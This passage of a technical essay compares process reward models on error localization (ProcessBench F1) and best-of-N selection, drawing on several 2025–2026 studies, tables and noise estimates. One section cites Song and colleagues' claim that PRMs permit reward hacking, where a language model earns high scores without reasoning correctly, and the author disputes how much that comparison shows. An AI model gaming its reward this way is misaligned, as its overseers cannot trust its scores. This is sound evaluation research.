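
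*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) plots the scores of several reward models on two solutions. It warns that a PRM trained to rank steps against each other may give high scores after a fatal error, whereas the scores from the paper's own model drop at the error and stay low. The two solutions illustrate this difference but don't show how common it is.

A reward model that predicts the quality of a whole response can reasonably give high scores after an error. Nikulkov's reward model scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers that had 10 in place of 8. The score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. The recovery makes sense because nine of the ten numbers were correct.

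Repaired errors create a more basic conflict. Suppose a solution makes an error at step 2, builds on it at step 3, corrects it at step 4 and reaches the right answer at step 5. The labelling rules in *Beyond the First Error* (2025) mark a later step as incorrect if it builds on an error and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a new, error-free approach. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tells a language model to mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning corrected a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right.

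Under these rules, steps 2 and 3 are wrong and the others are right. A PRM that learned the rules well might output 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which correctly locates the first error at step 2. Scoring the solution by its minimum, 0.1, would rank it with solutions that reach wrong answers, while scoring it by its last step, 0.9, would rank it with those that reach right answers. Which is better depends on whether the user wants a flawless solution or a right answer.

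### Different solutions, different costs

Even a PRM with well-placed, well-scaled scores can do better on one test than on the other, because the tests usually use different solutions. ProcessBench's solutions come from twelve language models, while those in Zhang and colleagues' main best-of-8 test all come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A PRM that is good at recognising that model's mistakes has an advantage in the best-of-8 test, but the advantage would mostly average out over the twelve models in ProcessBench.

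The two tests also differ in their mix of right and wrong answers. For GSM8K, Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, so a PRM has many errors to find. In the best-of-8 test on the same source of problems, majority vote was right on 96.7%, and perfect selection would have reached 98.1%. Two PRMs with very different localization scores can therefore get nearly the same best-of-8 score, and chance can easily decide which ranks higher.

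The tests also charge different prices for the same mistakes. Suppose PRM X flags every flawed solution at the right step but also flags half of the clean ones. PRM Y passes every clean solution but flags only half of the flawed ones, again at the right step. Both have a localization F1 of 66.7. In a best-of-8 test, assume that each PRM picks at random among the solutions it hasn't flagged, or among all eight if it has flagged them all. If its mistakes are independent, it picks a clean solution this often:

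| | PRM X, many false alarms | PRM Y, many missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 clean and 2 flawed solutions | 99.6% | 87% |
| 1 clean and 7 flawed solutions | 56% | 25% |

A false alarm does little harm when another clean solution is available, while a missed error adds a flawed solution to those the PRM might pick.

### A perfect localizer judged by final answers

The last cause is the labels. A ranking test based on final answers counts a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through flawed steps, but a model that locates errors perfectly would flag those steps. The ProcessBench experts found such solutions often enough to put that model well below the top of the ranking test.

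Suppose a PRM locates every first error, gives all clean solutions one score, and gives all flawed solutions a lower one. An evaluator then computes its AUROC with final answers as the labels. Every wrong-answer solution kept in ProcessBench is flawed, so a clean right-answer solution always outscores a wrong-answer one. A flawed right-answer solution always ties with it, and a tie counts half. If $f$ is the share of right-answer solutions that are flawed,

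$$\text{AUROC} = (1-f)\times 1 + f\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\frac{f}{2}$$

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-answer solutions | 200 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Clean ones among them | 193 | 406 | 339 | 241 |
| Share flawed, $f$ | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| AUROC of the perfect localizer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

On Omni-MATH, pairing each of 500 right-answer solutions with each of 500 wrong-answer solutions gives 250,000 pairs. The 241 right-answer solutions without errors win all their pairs, which gives 241 × 500 = 120,500 wins. The other 259 right-answer solutions contain errors and tie in all their pairs. Each tie counts as half a win, so these 259 × 500 = 129,500 ties add 64,750. The total is 185,250 out of 250,000, or 74.1%.

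A program that only compares final answers with the reference beats the localizer on this test, with an AUROC of 1. When solutions are instead labeled clean or flawed, the localizer's AUROC is 1 and the program's is 0.83, because the program gives the 259 flawed solutions with right answers the same score as the clean ones.

The AUROC of 0.74 depends on the ties, because perfect localization doesn't determine how a PRM ranks flawed solutions against each other. The AUROC would be 1 if the PRM scored every flawed right-answer solution above every wrong-answer one, and 0.48 if it did the reverse. A real PRM might exceed 0.74 if it lowers scores less for small errors that don't change the final answer.

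Best-of-N is more forgiving than AUROC here. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good PRM may get a lower best-of-N result because it gives low scores to flawed right-answer solutions. For a perfect localizer, this happens only when no clean solution is available, because otherwise it picks a clean one and gets the answer right. Suppose each right-answer solution is flawed with a probability of 51.8%, as on Omni-MATH, independently of the others. With eight samples, the perfect localizer picks a right answer this often:

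| Right answers among the eight samples | Perfect localizer picks a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 96% |

The penalty applies mainly to problems that the solution writer rarely solves. In practice it would probably be larger than this, because flawed solutions to the same problem often share a mistake, so the solutions that reach the right answer are more likely to all be flawed.

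The mismatch may be even wider for agents, since an agent can often undo a mistake and carry on. *SCOPE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in annotated runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, 29.8% of the steps in successful runs were wrong and 42.4% of the steps in failed runs were right. These figures count steps, so they don't show how many successful runs contained an error. If errors were independent and each run had five steps, about 83% of successful runs would contain at least one error, and a perfect localizer that gave every run with an error the same score would have an AUROC of about 0.59. If errors clustered in a few runs, more successful runs would be free of errors and the AUROC would be closer to 1.

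## What studies found when they took both scores

Invented scores show that the two tests can give conflicting results. The fullest data on how often this happens with real reward models come from Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team, who ran the same models through best-of-8 and ProcessBench in January 2025.

### Three kinds of training labels

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on step labels from three sources: Monte Carlo sampling, a language model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and humans. The first two sources provided labels for the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels came from Lightman and colleagues and covered about 264,000 solutions to MATH problems. For best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to every problem in seven test sets, and the PRM picked the one with the highest product of step scores.

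| Training labels | Best-of-8, seven sets (%) | Localization F1, average | Best-of-8, OlympiadBench (%) | Localization F1, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 19.4 |
| Language model | 65.3 | 46.5 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 | 44.0 | 50.7 |

The three PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two averages, but their best-of-8 averages span only 1.0 point, while their F1 averages span 16.4. Majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs, and perfect selection would have scored 74.7%.

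The reversal in the averages also doesn't appear on every problem set. On OlympiadBench problems, the PRMs rank in the same order on both tests, although their best-of-8 scores are only about three problems apart. On GSM8K, the PRM with Monte Carlo labels came first on both tests.

Most of the 1.0-point gap between the averages comes from one test set, Minerva Math, where the PRM with Monte Carlo labels scored 41.9% and the one with human labels scored 37.1%, a difference of 13 out of 272 problems. Without Minerva Math, the gap shrinks to about 0.4 points.

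### Which differences exceed noise

A rough calculation gives the size of the noise. Suppose that on 10% of the problems in each set, one PRM picks a right answer and the other a wrong one. With $n_i$ problems in set $i$, the margin of error for the gap between two seven-set averages is

$$1.96 \times \frac{1}{7}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{0.1}{n_i}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

Most of this comes from the smallest sets. The gap between Monte Carlo and human labels is barely larger than the margin of error, and the other two gaps are smaller than it. A ProcessBench average has a margin of about 2 points, so the F1 gaps of 6.4 and 10.0 are well beyond noise.

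In an earlier trial, Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs on Monte Carlo labels, one using yes-or-no labels and the other using the share of continuations that succeeded. Both had a localization F1 of 40.2, but their best-of-8 averages were 65.5 and 64.4. That 1.1-point gap is slightly larger than the best-of-8 gap between the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels and the one trained on human labels.

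These experiments are good evidence that a PRM can become much better at locating errors without becoming better at best-of-8, but weak evidence that improved error location makes best-of-8 results worse.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Both scores fell as they raised the requirement. They also kept only the solutions where the Monte Carlo and language-model labels agreed on the error's location, about 40% of the data. This raised localization F1 well above that of Monte Carlo labels alone but hardly changed best-of-8.

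### Twelve reward models on both tests

Zhang and colleagues tested published reward models alongside their own. The table's fourth column gives the best result from three aggregation rules. The last column covers all 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain an error, and gives the share in which the PRM identified the error.

| Reward model | Localization F1 | Best-of-8, product (%) | Best-of-8, best rule (%) | Errors found in flawed right-answer solutions |
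|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 (product) | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 | 67.6 (product) | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 64.9 | 65.6 (minimum) | 33% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 64.8 | 65.6 (last step) | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM | 38.9 | 68.9 (single score) | – | – |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 64.2 | 65.0 (last step) | 18% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 64.2 | 64.5 (minimum) | 14% |
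| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 31.3 | 62.0 | 63.0 (minimum) | 21% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 31.2 | 61.6 | 62.5 (minimum) | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 (last step) | 4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 (product) | 10% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 64.9 | 64.9 (product) | 12% |

The two scores most clearly reverse the ranking of the 72-billion-parameter ORM and the 7-billion-parameter PRM from the same team. The ORM scored higher at best-of-8, 68.9 to 67.6, but lower at localization, 38.9 to 73.5. Its best-of-8 lead is larger than the margin of error, and it was ahead or level on all seven test sets. Size probably explains much of that lead, since the ORM has about ten times as many parameters. Compared with the PRM of its own size, the ORM scored 0.4 points lower at best-of-8, effectively a tie, and 39.4 points lower at localization.

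Zhang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation between the two scores, so I calculated the correlations here from their published averages. Across all twelve models, Spearman's rank correlation between localization F1 and best-of-8 is 0.59, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.9. Without the three models that scored highest on best-of-8, the correlation is only 0.14.

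The correlation also depends on the set-up. It was 0.41 when Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and 0.62 when the smaller model wrote 64 solutions per problem on a somewhat different group of test sets. In that best-of-64 test, the ORM beat the 72-billion-parameter PRM by 1.3 points, but the whole lead comes from four of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition.

A critic model that locates errors better may select better solutions under one selection method but not another. As a critic, QwQ-32B-Preview has a localization F1 of 71.5, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 61.2. When Zhang and colleagues had each critic mark every step and picked the solution with the highest share of steps marked correct, QwQ scored 65.3% at best-of-8 and Qwen2.5 scored 65.5%. When the critics instead compared solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament, QwQ scored 67.6% and Qwen2.5 scored 66.6%.

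### Flawed right answers, last steps and aggregation

Every PRM tested, except the two that Zhang and colleagues released, missed the error in most solutions that reached the right answer despite a flawed step. Zhang and colleagues argue that this inflates best-of-8 scores, because a PRM that accepts such solutions gets full credit for their answers.

The type of training label seems to matter here. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels, located the error in 5.4% of solutions with wrong answers and 1.2% of flawed solutions with right answers. The PRM trained on human labels located it in 30.6% and 28.2%, respectively. These percentages are derived from the published accuracies and the number of solutions of each kind. The weakness on flawed solutions with right answers is to be expected from Monte Carlo labels, which reflect the chance of reaching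 the right answer from a given step.

The Qwen team's own two PRMs also give their lowest score to the final step much less often than the four open PRMs that commonly do so. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern in those four to optimizing PRMs for best-of-N. That explanation seems incomplete, because the four did not do especially well at best-of-8. The two EurusPRMs came last, and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B scored about the same as most of the rest.

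The advice to use the last step's score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels also has mixed support. Using that score raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd from 64.3 to 65.4, but both RLHFlow PRMs, also trained on Monte Carlo labels, did best with the product of the step scores. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, using the last step's score was not the outright best rule for any PRM.

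The choice of aggregation rule can change a PRM's score more than the differences between training labels did. EurusPRM-Stage1 scored 58.8% with the last step and 62.5% with the minimum. Giving every PRM its best rule raises the rank correlation across the twelve models from 0.59 to 0.76. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because the rules were chosen by their results on the test itself, but it suggests that some of the apparent disagreement comes from an unsuitable aggregation rule.

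### The same PRMs on new solutions

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, repeated part of this comparison. They generated new solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and tested the published PRMs on them, using the minimum rule. Eight PRMs and four test sets appear in both studies. The best-of-8 averages in the table cover those four sets and use the minimum rule for both studies.

| PRM | Localization F1 | Best-of-8, Zhang and colleagues (%) | Best-of-8, Ding and colleagues (%) |
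|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 31.3 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 31.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 67.3 | 69.0 |

The top two PRMs kept their places, but the order below them changed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd went from joint third to joint last, and EurusPRM-Stage2 gained 2.9 points. New solutions alone probably don't explain that gain, because the majority vote changed by only 0.3 points. The teams may have computed scores differently for the EurusPRMs, which are implicit reward models.

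Ding and colleagues also found two models that tied at best-of-8 but differed in localization. Their own PRM, trained on cleaned-up Monte Carlo labels, matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 70.1%, but its localization F1 was 59.1, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen model.

### Training on outcomes and improving at steps

All the comparisons so far are between finished models. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tracked both abilities while a model trained. In their method, TIPS, a language model reasons about a solution in writing, labels every step and then judges the final answer. The reward is 1 if that last judgement is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Training on mathematics used only 3,200 solutions.

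| Model | Localization F1, before and after | Best-of-8 (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 → 77.7 | 71.6 → 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 → 85.2 | 72.8 → 73.3 |

The thinking model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, gained 24.9 points of F1 and 0.5 points at best-of-8. Perfect selection would have reached 78.1% at best-of-8, which left limited room to improve, but training closed only about a tenth of the gap to that score. The 0.5-point gain is also small enough to be noise.

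Before training, the two tests ranked these models in opposite orders, with the thinking model better at best-of-8 and worse at localization. Its F1 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K was only 52.1, although it solves 80% of the problems in the AIME 2026 competition. I suspect some of its critiques were unfinished or badly formatted. If so, part of its F1 gain from training came from learning to give usable answers.

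Better problem-solving doesn't seem to explain the rest. Fan and colleagues trained the Instruct model to solve problems, again with rewards for right answers. Its AIME score rose slightly, from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its localization F1 fell from 63.8 to 62.8.

They offer a theoretical reason why rewards for judging outcomes should teach a model about steps. Let $Z$ be the model's written reasoning, $\mathbf{Y}$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the final answer is right, and $R$ what the model has encoded before it starts to reason. If the model judges the outcome wrongly with probability $P_e$, then

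$$I(Z;\mathbf{Y}\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid\mathbf{Y},R)$$

The left side measures how much information the reasoning contains about the step labels. On the right, $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome and $H_b$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event. If the outcome is hard to see at a glance, the model judges it accurately, and the step labels nearly determine it, then the reasoning must contain some information about the steps.

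The bound doesn't guarantee localization. Reasoning could satisfy it by showing only whether the final answer was right, without identifying the first wrong step. Whether the answer is right is at most one bit of information, while identifying the first error in a nine-step solution, or saying that there is none, can take up to 3.3 bits. So the evidence that TIPS improves localization is experimental.

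Fan and colleagues tracked three models during training and found correlations of 0.78 to 1.00 between outcome accuracy and step scores across checkpoints of each model. Any two abilities that improve steadily during training will be highly correlated, so these correlations are weak evidence that one test can replace the other when a developer compares different models.

The outcome accuracy of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rose quickly, but its localization F1 peaked early and then fell, a decline that outcome accuracy alone would not have shown. A version of the same model that had first learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved on both measures, and its F1 then held steady. Fan and colleagues suggest that the weaker model learned to predict that a solution was wrong without properly checking its steps.

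### Where ProcessBench stands in 2026

Fan and colleagues list recent localization F1 scores on ProcessBench, a selection of which appears here.

| Model | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | prompted critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | trained on outcomes | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | prompted critic | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | prompted critic | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
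| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | trained on step labels | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | trained on step labels | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | trained on step labels | 85.8 | 66.4 | 74.3 |

When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, the best open PRM from outside its own team scored 42.1. The best trained PRM in this list scores twice that with 4 billion parameters. o1-mini, from 2024, still has the top score in the list. The list leaves out the strongest general models of late 2026, so it shows the progress of trained PRMs, not the highest score now possible.

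Scores for the same model can also differ between papers. Fan and colleagues give EurusPRM-Stage2 an average of 46.6, while Zhang and colleagues give it 31.3. Different thresholds or ways of computing step scores could produce such a gap, so a lead of a few points means little when the scores come from different papers.

A model can locate an error correctly and still explain it inaccurately. Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked 60 critiques by the TIPS version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model correctly located the first error, or correctly reported none, in 47 cases, but its explanation was accurate in only 38 of those.

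### PRMBench against best-of-8

Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs' PRM-Scores on PRMBench with their best-of-8 results on MATH and OlympiadBench. The PRM-Score covers all steps, not only the first error. The two rankings had a Somers' D of −0.05, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. That corresponds to 10 of the 21 pairs of PRMs being in the same order on both tests and 11 in the opposite order.

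Song and colleagues take this as a sign that PRMs are open to reward hacking, in which a language model learns to earn high scores without reasoning correctly. Their main example is MathShepherd-7B, which had the lowest PRM-Score (47.0) but beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at best-of-8, 74.3 to 73.4.

I don't think we can conclude much from the comparison. All seven best-of-8 averages lie between 72.7 and 75.1, so small errors could easily change their order. Their standard deviation is 0.81, compared with 6.40 for the PRM-Score. With seven models, chance alone can produce a Somers' D anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. MathShepherd's low PRM-Score is also partly due to the formula, which favors PRMs that accept nearly every step.

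### Tool-using agents

*AgentProcessBench* covers a much wider range of ability, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The 20 models label each step of an agent's run as helpful, neutral or harmful, and also judge whether the run succeeded. Their accuracy on steps has a correlation of 0.81 with their accuracy on whole runs, and 0.90 with their accuracy in naming the exact first error. Naming the first error is harder than labelling steps. The best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and gave the right first-error answer for 65.8% of runs.

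Similar models can still differ. Llama and Qwen models that judged about 57% of whole runs correctly had clearly different step accuracies.

The benchmark also includes a best-of-8 test on GAIA, a set of research tasks for agents. One selection method keeps the runs that the model judges successful and picks among them by their step labels. With this method, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking reached 64.2% and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview 58.5%, although Gemini was better at naming first errors on GAIA, 53.2% to 49.2%. The best-of-8 percentages fit a test of 53 tasks, so the gap would be three tasks, which is too few to show that the two scores rank the models differently.

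TIPS raised the average first-error accuracy of three models by 2.5 to 5.4 points here, less than in mathematics. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser link between steps and outcomes, since an agent can fail by leaving something out even if no single step is clearly wrong.

### Large gaps agree, small gaps don't

*AgentProcessBench* finds strong agreement and Song and colleagues find none, but they compare very different groups of models. To see how much the gap between models matters, I counted every pair of models within four studies that report both localization F1 and best-of-N. Three are by Zhang and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues. The fourth is *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, which compares six ways of training a PRM from the same base model.

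| Gap in localization F1 | Pairs | Same order at best-of-N | Opposite order | Tied at best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 60 | 27 | 29 | 4 |
| 10 to 20 points | 40 | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| Over 20 points | 72 | 69 | 2 | 1 |

When two models are less than 10 points apart on F1, the better localizer is no more likely than the other to score higher on best-of-N. When they are more than 20 points apart, the better localizer scores higher in all but two pairs. One of those pairs compares the large ORM with the small PRM, and in the other the best-of-8 scores differ by 0.1 points. Two of the studies share eight PRMs and their F1 scores, so the pairs aren't independent and the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

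Models' results on one score predict their order on the other better than they predict the size of the gaps between them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K leads RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B by 29.9 points on F1, but the two tied at best-of-8 in one study and were 0.3 points apart in another.

Many of the reversals between close models are probably noise, but some are too large for that. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports a localization F1 of 32.5 for a PRM trained with the ImplicitPRM method and 27.8 for one trained with MathShepherd. When each PRM chose among 64 solutions by a weak model, Mistral-7B, to each of 500 MATH problems, ImplicitPRM got 17.6% right and MathShepherd 33.2%, a difference of 78 problems. The order reversed when they chose among eight solutions by the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, with ImplicitPRM at 70.4% and MathShepherd at 67.2%.

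Comparing PRMs by the results of reinforcement learning can put them in yet another order. *ScalePRM* compares two PRMs trained on the same step labels, one of which explains each judgement before giving it. That PRM had a slightly lower localization F1 (65.7 against 67.5), but the language model trained with its rewards did better on all six math tests, averaging 47.4% against 44.1%.

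## Choosing a score for a given use and reporting it

The best test of a reward model depends on which of its mistakes do the most harm. In best-of-N, a false alarm rarely matters if other good answers are available, but in a search that prunes unfinished solutions, it can remove the only route to the right answer.

### Picking one of several answers

Best-of-N is the most direct test of a reward model that will select among solutions. The developer should run it on their own kind of problem, with the language model that will write the solutions and the N they plan to use. Localization F1 is a fallback. In the studies that measured both, it reliably predicted which of two reward models would select better only when their F1 scores differed by more than 20 points.

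If people will read the chosen solution, its steps should be right as well as its final answer. A tutoring company, for example, should have someone read a sample of the chosen solutions and count how many contain a wrong step.

### Pruning a search

Some search systems discard an unfinished solution as soon as one step scores below a threshold. Correct accuracy matters most for these systems, because it is the share of error-free solutions they would keep to the end. Flagging an error late matters less, because it mostly just wastes computing time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passes 83.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench, so it would discard about one in six.

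Some systems keep the best few partial solutions at each step. They need a PRM that can rank partial solutions to the same problem, which neither standard test measures. They may also do better with a PRM that scores the chance of reaching a correct answer than with one that scores whether the steps so far are correct, because a correct start that rarely leads to an answer is worth dropping. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, which estimate that chance, could therefore suit a search even if its F1 for locating first errors is low.

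*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that verifier-guided methods can become less effective as the number of samples grows, because the verifier misranks candidates or prunes good ones, especially on hard or unfamiliar tasks. The safest test is to run the search itself and compare it with best-of-N using the same amount of compute.

### Rewarding solutions in training

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards any solution with a correct final answer, even if the reasoning is flawed. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether withholding the reward from flawed solutions helps. They trained two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. In one version the reward depended only on the final answer, and in the other the reasoning also had to pass a check.

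The reasoning check raised the average score over seven tests from 37.1% to 41.7% for the smaller model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the larger one. Results improved in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, where the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell sharply, from 41.3% to 31.6%.

PRIME is also a benchmark of 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in science, mathematics and engineering, labelled by experts. Wang and colleagues trained both language models with five verifiers and compared the results with the verifiers' benchmark scores:

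| Verifier | Final answers judged correctly (%) | Whole solutions judged correctly (%) | Flawed right-answer solutions caught (%) | 8B model after training (%) | 14B model after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 | 4.7 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 75.2 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 | 77.3 | 29.4 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0 | 79.7 | 36.8 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
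| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0 | 81.6 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Accuracy on whole solutions explains 94% of the variation in the 8B results and 92% in the 14B results. Accuracy on final answers, calculated from the same table, explains only 55% and 44%. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only five verifiers (the 95% interval around 94% starts at about 35%), but they suggest that checking the reasoning is better than checking only the final answer.

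The reward in this experiment was a single yes-or-no judgement of the whole solution. The results therefore support testing a training reward on how well it separates error-free solutions from flawed ones, but they don't show that locating the first error helps.

### Giving credit to steps in training

A PRM's step scores can also be added to the reward, but high scores for wrong solutions can then mislead training. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of a solution to an optimization problem that wrongly assumed all four variables were equal and reached the wrong answer. Its reasoning was otherwise orderly, and its combined step score was 0.736.

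Their method, PROGRS, compares wrong solutions only with each other. If $S_i$ is the combined step score of solution $i$, the bonus is

$$\tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{S}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem. In the example that average was 0.643, so the bonus shrinks to 0.093. The next table compares three ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight solutions per problem.

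| Reward | MATH-500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | MinervaMath (%) | AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 31.3 | 14.6 | 48.8 |
| Final answer plus absolute step scores | 67.8 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 54.0 |
| Final answer plus PROGRS bonus | 74.9 | 35.1 | 22.1 | 59.0 |

Absolute step scores gave no benefit on the first two tests but helped on the other two. The PROGRS bonus was better on all four. Part of its advantage may come simply from rewarding right answers more strongly. Wrong solutions had an average step score of about 0.56, and PROGRS lowers their average bonus to 0 but leaves the bonus for right solutions unchanged. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS again led on MATH-500, but an answer-only baseline beat it on AMC 2023, 66.0% to 57.0%.

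Replacing the answer check with step scores is riskier still. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the product of its step scores alone, and it reached 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for ordinary answer-only training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored less than a point below answer-only training. VeriGate uses step scores only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, because answer rewards then give the model nothing to learn from. It brought the smaller model to 41.6%, although another answer-only method, Dr. GRPO, reached 44.4%.

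Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested first-error location more directly. On problems that a language model mostly failed, they gave each wrong solution partial credit for the expected share of steps before its first error. Accuracy on MATH-500 after training was 75.7%, compared with 75.3% after training with the answer check alone. They treat differences of 1 to 2 points as unresolved unless a paired test shows otherwise, so the 0.4-point gap is not evidence of a benefit.

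Best-of-N alone isn't enough for choosing a training reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models for coding agents that improved best-of-N selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning was stable with one and collapsed with the other. The better model's AUROC was 0.095 higher, and it was about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores matched the actual success rate more closely. With only one pair of models, the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

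A short training run is the best final test. It needs an answer-only baseline. Ideally it also has a random-reward baseline, because some models improve during reinforcement learning even when the reward carries no information. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, a random reward raised MATH-500 accuracy by 0.65 points, while using their judge as the reward raised it by 4.65.

### Pointing a reviewer to a fault

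Locating the first error matters most when a person will check the flagged step. The developer should consider both error accuracy and the number of false alarms expected in the solutions that person will review.

For example, suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are flawed. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's accuracy on Omni-MATH is 55.2% for flawed solutions and 83.0% for clean ones. At those rates, it would locate about 55 errors exactly and flag 153 clean solutions, or almost three false alarms for every correctly placed flag. If that is too many, the developer can lower the threshold and accept more missed errors.

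### What to report

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret the scores:

1. Error accuracy and correct accuracy beside the localization F1, with the number of solutions behind each.
2. The threshold, the data used to choose it, and how the evaluator calculated the step scores.
3. The aggregation rule behind any whole-solution score.
4. Error accuracy on flawed right-answer solutions alone.
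5. Whether the model saw a reference answer.
6. The language model that wrote the candidate solutions and, for best-of-N, the value of N and the results of majority vote and perfect selection.

The second and third items can differ between models in the same table. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, three of the six PRMs have a tuned threshold and use the minimum for best-of-N, while the other three need no threshold and use the product. A gap between the two groups may therefore come partly from the scoring rules.

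The same caution applies to BetaPRM's small gain over a standard PRM on VisualProcessBench, because Li and colleagues subtracted half a standard deviation from BetaPRM's step scores before applying the threshold.

For the fourth item, the number of solutions matters as much as the percentage. ProcessBench has 259 solutions from Omni-MATH that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, but only seven from GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues average the four subsets equally, which gives those seven solutions a quarter of the weight. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 58.1% on that average and 66% when all 521 solutions count equally.

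A reference answer can make error detection look much better without improving the check of the reasoning, so Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing without one. They also judged the reference answer to be incorrect or physically defective for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely. The verifiers in PRIME saw reference answers, so their scores aren't comparable with those of a PRM that sees only the problem and the solution.

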